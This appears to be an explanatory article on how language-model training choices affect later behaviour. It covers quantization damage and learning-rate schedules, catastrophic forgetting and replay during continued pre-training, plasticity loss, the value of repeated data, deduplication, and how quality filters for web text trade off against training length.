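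According to this formula, extra text must eventually do more harm than good to a model that will be quantized. By the Chinchilla law, each doubling of the text removes about 22% of the remaining data term, so the gain keeps shrinking, while the damage from rounding grows by a larger amount each time. Suppose that the data term is 0.10, the damage is 0.01, and a is 0.5 (a value chosen only for illustration). The first doubling lowers the loss by 0.022 and adds 0.004 of damage. The fourth lowers the loss by only about 0.010 and adds 0.012 of damage, so the quantized model gets worse. Kumar and colleagues observed this reversal in their runs at the highest ratios of tokens to parameters, up to roughly 1,000. They suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so any disturbance does more damage.

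Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute that explanation in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, covering models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. SmolLM3 again gives the clearest result. The damage from 4-bit rounding rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed nearly flat until about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall. By then the model had trained on over 3,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond the range in which Kumar and colleagues had found the damage growing.

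In the OLMo 2 family, the damage rose gradually while the learning rate fell slowly, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell more steeply at the end. The pattern appeared in models of four sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. At several points, from 12 billion tokens onwards, they copied the model and lowered the copy's learning rate. Rounding damaged all the finished copies by a similar amount, although some had trained on several times as much text as others. The damage from rounding had risen only slightly while the learning rate was constant.

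They then repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment in models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. When the learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, training on more text led to more damage from quantization, as in the original experiment. When they kept the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it at the end, the damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The second schedule could also give a lower loss before quantization, so undertraining alone doesn't explain why quantization damaged these models less.

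The final learning rate, too, is only part of the explanation. In one comparison, a run with a high peak rate and a long, gradual decay suffered less damage than runs that held a lower rate constant before decaying it. Larger peak rates generally helped, as did averaging the parameters of several checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate. The averaged models were slightly worse at full precision than those whose rate was lowered, but matched or beat them at 3 bits per parameter.

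SmolLM3 also became less fragile again once pre-training had ended. Further training on long documents reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, a later stage aimed at reasoning increased it, and two rounds of fine-tuning then reduced it. If storing too much text caused the fragility, every one of these stages should have increased it.

### How much is down to the text?

Training on more text seems to have some effect of its own in very small models. In the repeat of Kumar and colleagues' experiment, damage to the 70-million-parameter model still increased with training under the second schedule, though more slowly. The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues also support this, because all those models finished with a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens.

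But those runs don't fully separate the effect of more text from the effect of the learning rate. When a schedule stretches to fit the run, a model trained on more text also spends more steps at low learning rates. If the decay takes up the last 10% of training, it lasts 1.2 billion tokens in a 12-billion-token run and 19.2 billion in a 192-billion-token run. Watts and colleagues showed that a shorter decay reduces forgetting even when the total amount of text stays the same, so some of the apparent effect of more text could come from the longer decay.

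A better test would be to take one model after, say, 3, 6 and 10 trillion tokens, lower the learning rate over the same number of steps each time, and then fine-tune each resulting model. The experiment with the 160-million-parameter copies came close to this for quantization, but those were trained on only about 625 tokens per parameter. Rofin and colleagues couldn't make this comparison for fine-tuning because they had checkpoints from only a single run of each model.

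The evidence on larger models is also uneven. The quantization results extend to models with 32 billion parameters, but quantization doesn't teach a model anything, and fine-tuning may move its parameters in more harmful directions. Rofin and colleagues ran their fine-tuning experiments mostly on models with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline, but it was trained on a modest number of tokens per parameter. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, is now a large part of how developers finish their models, but Springer and colleagues and Watts and colleagues left it to future work.

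Developers can guard against the problem without knowing its cause. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pre-training, so they can fine-tune several checkpoints and keep the one that performs best. With OLMo-1B, this method would have selected the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens over the finished model, even though the finished model scored better on every test before fine-tuning.

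## What happens when a model is trained on one dataset after another?

A model trained on one dataset and then another usually gets worse at the first. The second round of training may be short, as in fine-tuning, or it may continue pre-training on hundreds of billions of new tokens, for example to teach the model another language or bring it up to date. The model forgets much less when developers mix the old and new data than when they train on the same text in sequence. Some networks can also get worse at learning anything new after training for long enough, which is a separate problem.

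### Why the order matters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b. It takes a pair of numbers (x, y) and outputs a × x + b × y. Task A has one question, with the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 4. Task B also has one question, with the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 3. Setting a = 3 and b = 1 solves both, so the model has enough capacity for both tasks.

Suppose training starts with both parameters at zero and covers task A first. Both parameters affect the answer equally, so gradient descent raises them together until a = 2 and b = 2. Training on task B then raises a to 3 and leaves b alone, because b has no effect on task B's answer. The model now gets task B right but answers 5 on task A. It has partly forgotten task A, although the two tasks don't conflict.

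If training mixes the two tasks, both influence the parameters throughout, and the model settles at a = 3 and b = 1. Alternating between the tasks also brings the model closer to these values. Another round of task A followed by task B leaves a at 3 and lowers b to 1.5, and each further round halves the remaining error.

No setting of a model's parameters predicts all real text perfectly, so training on a mix of datasets leads to a compromise that keeps the average loss low. Once training no longer includes the old text, the loss no longer includes errors on that text, so nothing maintains the compromise.

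### Catastrophic forgetting

Severe losses of this kind are called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts one of their experiments. They trained a small network on 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% within ten, and to zero within fifteen. People who learned lists of word pairs one after another forgot the first list only gradually.

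French traces the problem to the design that makes such networks useful, in which one shared set of parameters handles everything. One classic remedy is to protect the parameters that the old task needs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which adds a penalty during training on the new task:

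penalty = (λ/2) × Σ importance × (new value − old value)²

The sum covers every parameter, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. A parameter's importance is an estimate of how much worse the model would do on the old task if that parameter changed, so parameters that hardly affect the old task can change freely. When Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on altered images of handwritten digits, it greatly reduced forgetting but made learning the new tasks slightly less efficient.

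The two-parameter model shows a weakness of EWC. Both parameters matter equally to task A, so the penalty holds a between 2 and 3 and keeps b at 2, which gives a wrong answer on both tasks. Lowering b to 1 would let a reach 3 without harming task A, but EWC can't reach that solution because its penalty treats each parameter separately.

### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity means that a network gets worse at learning new material, whether or not it remembers the old. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using a long sequence of image-recognition tasks of similar difficulty. The first might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones.

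On early tasks, networks correctly classified up to 88% of the test pictures. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because each test covered only the task the network had just trained on.

In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time while still training on the earlier ones. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same kinds. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

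Dohare and colleagues trained smaller networks on 800 scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another, and examined how the networks changed. Each unit combines its inputs and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. If a unit gives zero for every picture, the slopes for its incoming parameters are also zero, so training on those pictures can't revive it. By the end, up to 25% of the units had died in this way. The parameters had also grown in magnitude, which tends to slow learning, and many of the remaining units had become redundant.

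The remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets a unit that contributes little, as measured by the size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing parameters. The unit gets new random incoming parameters, while its outgoing ones start at zero so that the reset doesn't disturb what the network has already learned. In the final layer of the object-recognition network, which had 512 units, the method reset one unit about every 200 steps. Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment.

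Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires some randomness of this kind, but their results are less clear-cut. A plain penalty on large parameters also kept networks learning through at least 5,000 of the two-way picture tasks, but it helped only partly on the scrambled digits.

Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, made the problem worse on the digits, where about 60% of the units became inactive. This may be a concern for language models, but Dohare and colleagues didn't test any because a systematic study would have cost too much.

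### Updating a language model with new text

Forgetting occurs in language models, but mixing some of the old text into the new data (replay) prevents most of it. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues took a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. They then trained it on another 200 billion tokens of mostly German text, replacing some of the German with old text. The model's loss on the old text was 2.17 before this second stage.

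| Share of old text in the second stage | Final loss on old text | Final loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained from scratch on both datasets | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 2 billion tokens, or 1%, prevented about half the damage while barely worsening the model's German. With 50% replay, the updated model was slightly better on both languages than one retrained from scratch. When the new text was another English web dataset, the model forgot much less even without replay. Its loss on the old text rose to 2.44 without replay and to 2.23 with 5% replay.

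Ibrahim and colleagues also had to raise the learning rate again, because by the end of pre-training it had fallen to a tenth of its peak, and at that rate the model learned German too slowly. Raising it back to the peak and then lowering it again helped the model learn but increased forgetting, so they also needed replay. The combination also matched retraining for a model with 10 billion parameters on the English-to-English update. DeepSeek used a similar method, with 30% replay, to train its V2 model on 6 trillion more tokens. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the model got much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

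*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder case of repeated updates, training models with 3 billion parameters month by month on 114 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024. Without replay, the models forgot much of the older web. With a fixed share of replay and a gradually falling peak learning rate, they nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years. The retraining took 2.6 times as much computation. EWC did not prevent enough of the forgetting.

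More replay wasn't always better. When every past month got an equal share, less than 1% of the final update was left for new text, and the models learned the recent web poorly. Old text could also be out of date. Replay hurt predictions about PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly, but helped with mathematics, where old pages are still useful.

Developers who no longer have the old text can ask the model to write a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, first tried this with a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, starting with addition. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill, much as it did in 1989. The forgetting disappeared when a saved copy of the model generated practice examples of the old tasks for the next stage of training.

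It also worked on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model wrote passages resembling its pre-training text. Marek and colleagues then taught it Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages. This almost entirely prevented forgetting. Replay doesn't increase how much a model can store, however, and a very small model that was already nearly full could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English.

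Language models show a milder form of the forgetting seen in the sums experiment. Even without replay, Ibrahim and colleagues' model kept some of its ability to predict the old text, with the typical probability it gave to the correct token falling from 11.4% to 2.8%. Broad pre-training probably helps to limit forgetting. French cites early work in which a network first trained on random samples from a regular domain no longer forgot catastrophically, and *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reviews studies of language models in which pre-training reduced forgetting without eliminating it.

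Model size is a less certain protection against forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that, among models with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study, by Luo and colleagues, in which larger models forgot more after fine-tuning.

### Hidden facts and lost facts

A low score on old material doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone. French describes some networks that appeared to have forgotten everything but relearned it very quickly, and others that had lost it more deeply. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a language model recovered old facts without being shown them again.

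In one experiment, a model was first trained on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. It was then trained only on facts about new people, with answers from the same part of the vocabulary as those in set B. Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The recovery must have come from information that was still in the model.

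Early in the second stage, training pushes the model towards the new group of answers for people in both the old and new sets. Suppose the correct answer for somebody in set A scores 8, and the best answer from the new group scores 5. If the push adds 4 to every answer in the new group, the wrong answer now scores 9, and the model chooses it. But the correct answer still ranks first within its own group, so the model still stores the fact even though it answers wrongly.

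Normalisation then helps to reverse the push. It fixes the size of the model's signals, so a large shared push leaves less room for details about each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the push gets in the way, so training reduces it. But smaller changes to individual facts keep building up and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared push, the collapse disappeared. When the new answers came from both groups, there was little shared push to reverse, and recall of both old sets declined steadily.

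Lasting damage may also be concentrated in a few parts of the model. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the last-layer parameters that score tokens the new text rarely uses. Adam may be partly responsible, since dividing by √v can turn a rare token's tiny slopes into steps of ordinary size. A one-line change to the optimiser prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven of eight setups that were stable, which covered models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the same parameters after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, so the lost knowledge was not merely hidden.

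### Do language models stop learning?

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) provides the best evidence on plasticity in language models. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the token tables) on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so that Vietnamese was new to the model in every test.

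All the models eventually learned Vietnamese less efficiently. The two smallest declined from the second cycle onwards. Larger models improved at first, presumably because the other languages helped, and the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh cycle. The decline was much gentler than in the image networks, and differences between the languages were often large enough to obscure it.

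Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, and these eventually lost plasticity too, so changing languages abruptly wasn't the whole cause. It took 475 billion tokens of mixed text for the 27-million-parameter model to do worse than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. This is some evidence that long training can harm a model even without a change of dataset. But each language had a pool of only 100 billion tokens, so the longest runs must have repeated some text.

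The signs of plasticity loss seen in image networks were less reliable in these language models. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. Yet the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity even though its number of inactive units didn't keep rising, and the 106-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity while its parameters shrank. Resetting little-used units might therefore help only some language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest this remedy but didn't test it.

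Limiting parameter growth has more direct support. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay during pre-training let language models gain more from later fine-tuning.

Larger models keep their plasticity for longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted the start of the decline with

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters outside the token tables and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model ten times larger can therefore train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline begins. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, which is close to where OLMo-1B began to fine-tune worse. That match is weak support, because OLMo-1B's learning rate was also falling, whereas the multilingual models kept theirs constant after warming up.

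For 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment. The K2 Team's 7B model trained on more than twice that amount and still learned from fine-tuning, though it may have lost some plasticity.

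## What happens when the same data is repeated?

A language model can train on the same text about four times and gain nearly as much as it would from new text. After that, each pass helps less, and too many passes make the model worse at predicting other text. Repeating a small part of the corpus a hundred times can also do disproportionate harm when the rest is new.

### Why models see the same text twice

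Some repetition is accidental. Websites reuse templates, quote one another and copy code, as *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. *K2-V2*'s developers removed about 17% of the documents in its corpus as exact copies, which left 40.2 billion. Developers also repeat some data deliberately, because they often want to train a model on a good source such as Wikipedia more than once.

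Good text is also becoming scarce relative to computing power. The most recent estimate, from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), is that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure is adjusted for quality and accounts for training on the same text more than once. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

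*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text, while the computing power spent on pre-training quadruples each year. By the 20-token rule, four times the computing power calls for about twice the text. Many languages are already short of text. After filtering, one large web collection has only around 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

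### Repeating the whole corpus

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, some for hundreds of passes through their training text. They gave models of the same size the same total number of tokens but varied how many were new. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. In a separate comparison on 19 language tasks, models trained for up to about four passes scored about as well as those trained on new text.

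To describe what happens beyond four passes, they assumed that every repeat loses the same fraction of the value of the one before. Adding up the passes gives, approximately,

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. D′ is the effective data, meaning the amount of new text that would have been equally useful. The constant R* came out at about 15.4.

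For 100 billion tokens and four passes, R is 3. The repeats are then worth 100 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) = 273 billion new tokens, which makes 373 billion in all.

| Passes through 100 billion tokens | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 91% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 64% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 36% |
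| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion | 16% |

Under this formula, extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm, which is too optimistic. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs with many passes, but they excluded such runs as outliers when fitting the formula. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens and found that too many passes raised its loss on held-back text. The model was overfitting, meaning that it had begun to fit accidental details of its training data, as in the regression example.

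*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated text directly, by finding how much new text gave the same loss in a model of the same size. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. The older formula predicts that this drop would take about 25 passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs Chai and Xiong could check did worse than a single pass over the same text.

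The cost of repetition, compared with the same amount of training on new text, followed a simple rule:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

The loss here is measured in bits per byte of text. For a model with 300 million parameters trained on 1.5 billion unique tokens, four passes over the data give z = 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.012, while 16 passes give z = 3 and an extra loss of about 0.066.

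The rule helps resolve an apparent conflict over whether repetition harms larger models more. It does when all the models train on the same billion tokens. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion, which has many more parameters available to fit accidental patterns in the data. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more unique web text, the best number stayed at about four.

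The kind of text and the order in which it is repeated matter too. After 16 passes, a small model trained on code was well past its best, while one trained on books was not. Repeating each chunk of the corpus several times before moving to the next was far worse than repeating the whole corpus, and raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

### Getting more out of a small corpus

Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so a well-tuned run would probably reach their limits later. Kim and colleagues found that stronger weight decay prevents much of the overfitting. When trained on 200 million tokens with the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best setting for both was 3.2, about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models did better throughout the range tested. Tuned regularisation similarly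 removed the peak in regression.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start and data order, and averaged their predictions. The members of such a group, called an ensemble, overfit in different ways, so averaging can cancel some of their mistakes. With 200 million tokens, the lowest loss from the standard recipe was 3.75. They estimate that strong weight decay could lower it to 3.43 and ensembles to 3.17, and that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to reach 3.17.

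Those two lower figures are extrapolations to infinitely large models and, for the ensembles, to infinitely many models. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained had five models and was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. An ensemble also takes more computation to run, because every member has to process every question. They avoided much of this extra computation by having eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then training one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

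In more recent experiments, the limit on useful passes also depends heavily on the training method. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that a weight decay of 1.0 cuts the penalty for repetition by about 70%. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which also used weight decay, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did best after 8 to 20 passes through a billion tokens, depending on the batch size, and a 153-million-parameter model did best after roughly 90 to 110. *q0* (2026) reports about tenfold data efficiency from an ensemble of eight models that each made 32 passes through 100 million tokens.

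All of these corpora are tiny by current standards. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves suggest that the gains would continue with more data, but nobody has shown this with trillions of tokens.

In fine-tuning, repeating examples can even work better than adding new ones. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same number of training steps, many passes over a small set of long worked solutions could give better results than one pass over a larger set. In a 7-billion-parameter model, repeating 200 examples also caused less forgetting than using more examples once. Gekhman and colleagues saw serious harm after 50 passes, but their examples taught unfamiliar facts, whereas the worked solutions mostly show how to work through a problem.

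### Repeating a small part many times

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to a corpus that accidentally contains duplicates. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of these were new and the other 10% came from a small subset, repeated until it made up that share.

A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, was repeated 100 times. It performed about as well as a model with 340 to 400 million parameters. Repeating a larger subset a few times did much less harm, as did repeating a tiny subset thousands of times.

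Training wasted on repeats can't explain this much damage. Even if the repeats had taught the model nothing, it would still have trained on 90 billion new tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, removing the other 10 billion tokens would raise the loss by about 0.008, while halving the number of parameters would raise it by about 0.105.

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the repeated subset uses up capacity that the model needs for general patterns. This would explain why the damage peaks at an intermediate number of repeats. A billion tokens repeated ten times are too much for an 800-million-parameter model to memorise, so it processes them much like ordinary text. A million tokens repeated 10,000 times are easy to memorise, and doing so uses little capacity. The model can also memorise 100 million tokens, but this would use between an eighth and two-fifths of its capacity,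 based on storage measurements by Morris and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li.

Two further results support this explanation. The damage was greatest at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning the model had memorised it. The models also became especially bad at copying. Hernandez and colleagues gave them a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, which should become easier to predict with each copy. With only 3% of the training data repeated, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, though their general loss was no worse than that of a model about 13% smaller. The repetition had weakened their induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

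Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models and amounts of text matched to their size. The title overstates the results, since even at the worst number of repeats, the loss was only 1% to 4% higher than without repetition. Even so, the largest model, with 344 million parameters, did only as well as a model trained on new text with 67% of the computation.

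The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, to about 155 for the largest. Extending the fitted trend to a model with 8 billion parameters gives about seven. That model size is far outside the range the researchers tested, and they warn against using the trend for exact predictions in very large models.

They also found a similar peak in ordinary regression. Suppose a model predicts house prices from data that leave out the view. A house with a good view looks overpriced for its listed features. Among many different houses such discrepancies tend to cancel out, but if the same house appears 100 times, its discrepancy counts 100 times and distorts the weights. A few houses repeated very many times do limited harm, because the model can fit them exactly with only a few of its weights. The harm is greater when there are enough repeated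 houses to affect many weights and each is repeated often enough to distort them. In a language model, the damage may therefore show up in the induction heads without being caused by them.

### How many copies to remove

Deduplication means removing extra copies of repeated text from a corpus. The standard early study is *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), by Lee and colleagues. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of the web corpus C4: the original, one with near-duplicate documents removed, and one with repeated 50-token strings removed. According to the summary in *Merlin* (2026), removing repeated strings cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. It also reduced the overlap between training and test text that can make a model look better than it is.

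*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on deduplicated text memorised less, but noted that no practical method catches every duplicate in hundreds of gigabytes of data. Near-copies also contribute to memorisation, at about 80% of the rate of exact copies, according to a finding cited in *Merlin*.

The effect on general ability is less consistent. Muennighoff and colleagues found that deduplicating C4 didn't improve scores on their 19 tasks, though filtering in general helped more on a noisier collection. *FineWeb2* (2025) tested deduplication in several languages, training models on 350 billion tokens each. Most improved, but by very different amounts, and the researchers found no link between the improvement and how much text a language had. They got better results by recording how many copies each document had and restoring some copies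 based on that number. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

Experiments on partial repetition are consistent with keeping a few copies. When Chai and Xiong drew half of the training text from a subset that appeared twice, the extra loss was at most 0.004 bits per byte. When the subset appeared eight times, it was 0.022 to 0.034. A developer therefore gains most by removing the text that appears most often, and can leave many duplicate pairs in place.

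Deciding what counts as a copy is harder. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, two texts with the same meaning but different wording increasingly push the parameters in the same direction, much as exact duplicates do. A corpus varied enough for a small model could therefore be repetitive for a larger one, even after a filter has removed every exact copy.

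## Does junk text harm a model, and does filtering help?

Junk text makes training less efficient, so filtering it out usually produces a better model for the same amount of computation. But a filter that suits a short training run can be too strict for a long one, and large models can learn something from text that most filters discard. Junk seems more harmful when an already trained model is trained further on little else, as in the "brain rot" study.

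### From web pages to training text

Many pre-training corpora start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used everything in the archive from before 2023, a total of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, to compare ways of making a corpus. Each comparison kept the model, the number of training tokens and the training settings the same, so that only the text differed.

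The first step is to extract a page's text from its code. Models trained on text extracted by two specialised programs scored at least 2.5 points higher than models trained on Common Crawl's own extraction. The score is an average over 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing and 100 is perfect.

Next come simple rules. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several filters separately to a random sample of the same archive and measured how much text each one kept:

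| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (the three rules above and others like them) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb's rules, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Li and colleagues settled on a recipe called DCLM-Baseline. Applied to the full archive, it kept only 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, probably because a larger collection contains more duplicates. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from the same year, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the already filtered corpus it was drawn from.

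The quality classifier is a small program that scores each document. Li and colleagues trained theirs to tell ordinary web text from examples they considered good, including answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Among 7-billion-parameter models trained on about 280 billion tokens each, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the classifier. Guessing would give 25%. A very simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words did best, and human judgements of quality were of little use for finding good text.

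That range covers only the differences between filters. Mohri and colleagues also trained models on unfiltered text, and when training used little computing power, these models did worse than those trained on any of the five filtered versions.

Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train. But the two models differ in more than their data, so this comparison is weaker evidence for filtering than the comparisons with fixed settings.

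In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much each source contributes. The corpus for *K2-Horizon* combines web text with code, mathematics, scientific literature, text in several languages and a great deal of synthetic text.

### What a quality classifier selects

It's natural to assume that a stricter filter gives a corpus more like the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that it often doesn't, because of how the classifier calculates its score. For a well-trained classifier, the score is

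score = H / (H + W)

where H is how likely a document is among the good examples and W is how likely it is in ordinary web text. Suppose that one document has H = 4 and W = 2 (in any small unit), which gives a score of 0.67. Another has H = 1 and W = 0.1, which gives 0.91. The filter ranks the second document higher, although it is four times less typical of the good examples, because it is very unlike the rest of the web.

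Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered using one of five sets of good examples. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training. As the filters became stricter, the models generally scored better on a set of easy science questions. But with most sets, the models' loss on the good examples fell at first and then rose. With the strictest filters, it was sometimes higher than for a model trained on unfiltered text.

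The filter removed text that resembled the more ordinary part of the good examples. Removing it often helped, since that part had less in common with the test questions. This may also explain why training on the filtered web text could work better than training on the good examples directly. But when the good examples were mathematical web pages, the strictest filter also lowered the science scores, probably because the text it kept was too specialised. A filter can be too strict even when plenty of text is left.

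### Why the best filter depends on the length of training

A strict filter also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it, and each repeat helps less than the one before. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match images with captions. They compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the 10% that a popular filter kept.

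After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tests than the one trained on unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on unfiltered data scored higher. By then, the other model had seen each of its examples about 35 times.

Goyal and colleagues assumed that the usefulness of data halves after a fixed number of repeats, τ:

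usefulness after k repeats = initial usefulness × (1/2)^(k/τ)

As a simplified example for text, suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of clean text and 10 billion of mediocre text. The first pass is worth 18 points for the clean text and 10 for the mediocre text, which is roughly the ratio Goyal and colleagues found between the best tenth of their data and the fourth-best tenth. Suppose also that τ is 4 and that the points add up.

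| Tokens processed | Clean text only | Both, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 33 | 28 |
| 40 billion | 57 | 52 |
| 60 billion | 73 | 71 |
| 80 billion | 85 | 88 |

The fifth pass through the clean text adds only 9 points, less than the first pass through the mediocre text. With a budget of 80 billion tokens, the developer would do better still with six passes through the clean text and two through the mediocre text, for a total of about 92 points. Repeating good text more often than mediocre text can therefore work better than a strict cut-off.

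In the image experiments, keeping the top 10% of the data worked best for up to 100 million training examples, the top 20% for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. These numbers apply to one collection of captions and may not hold for text.

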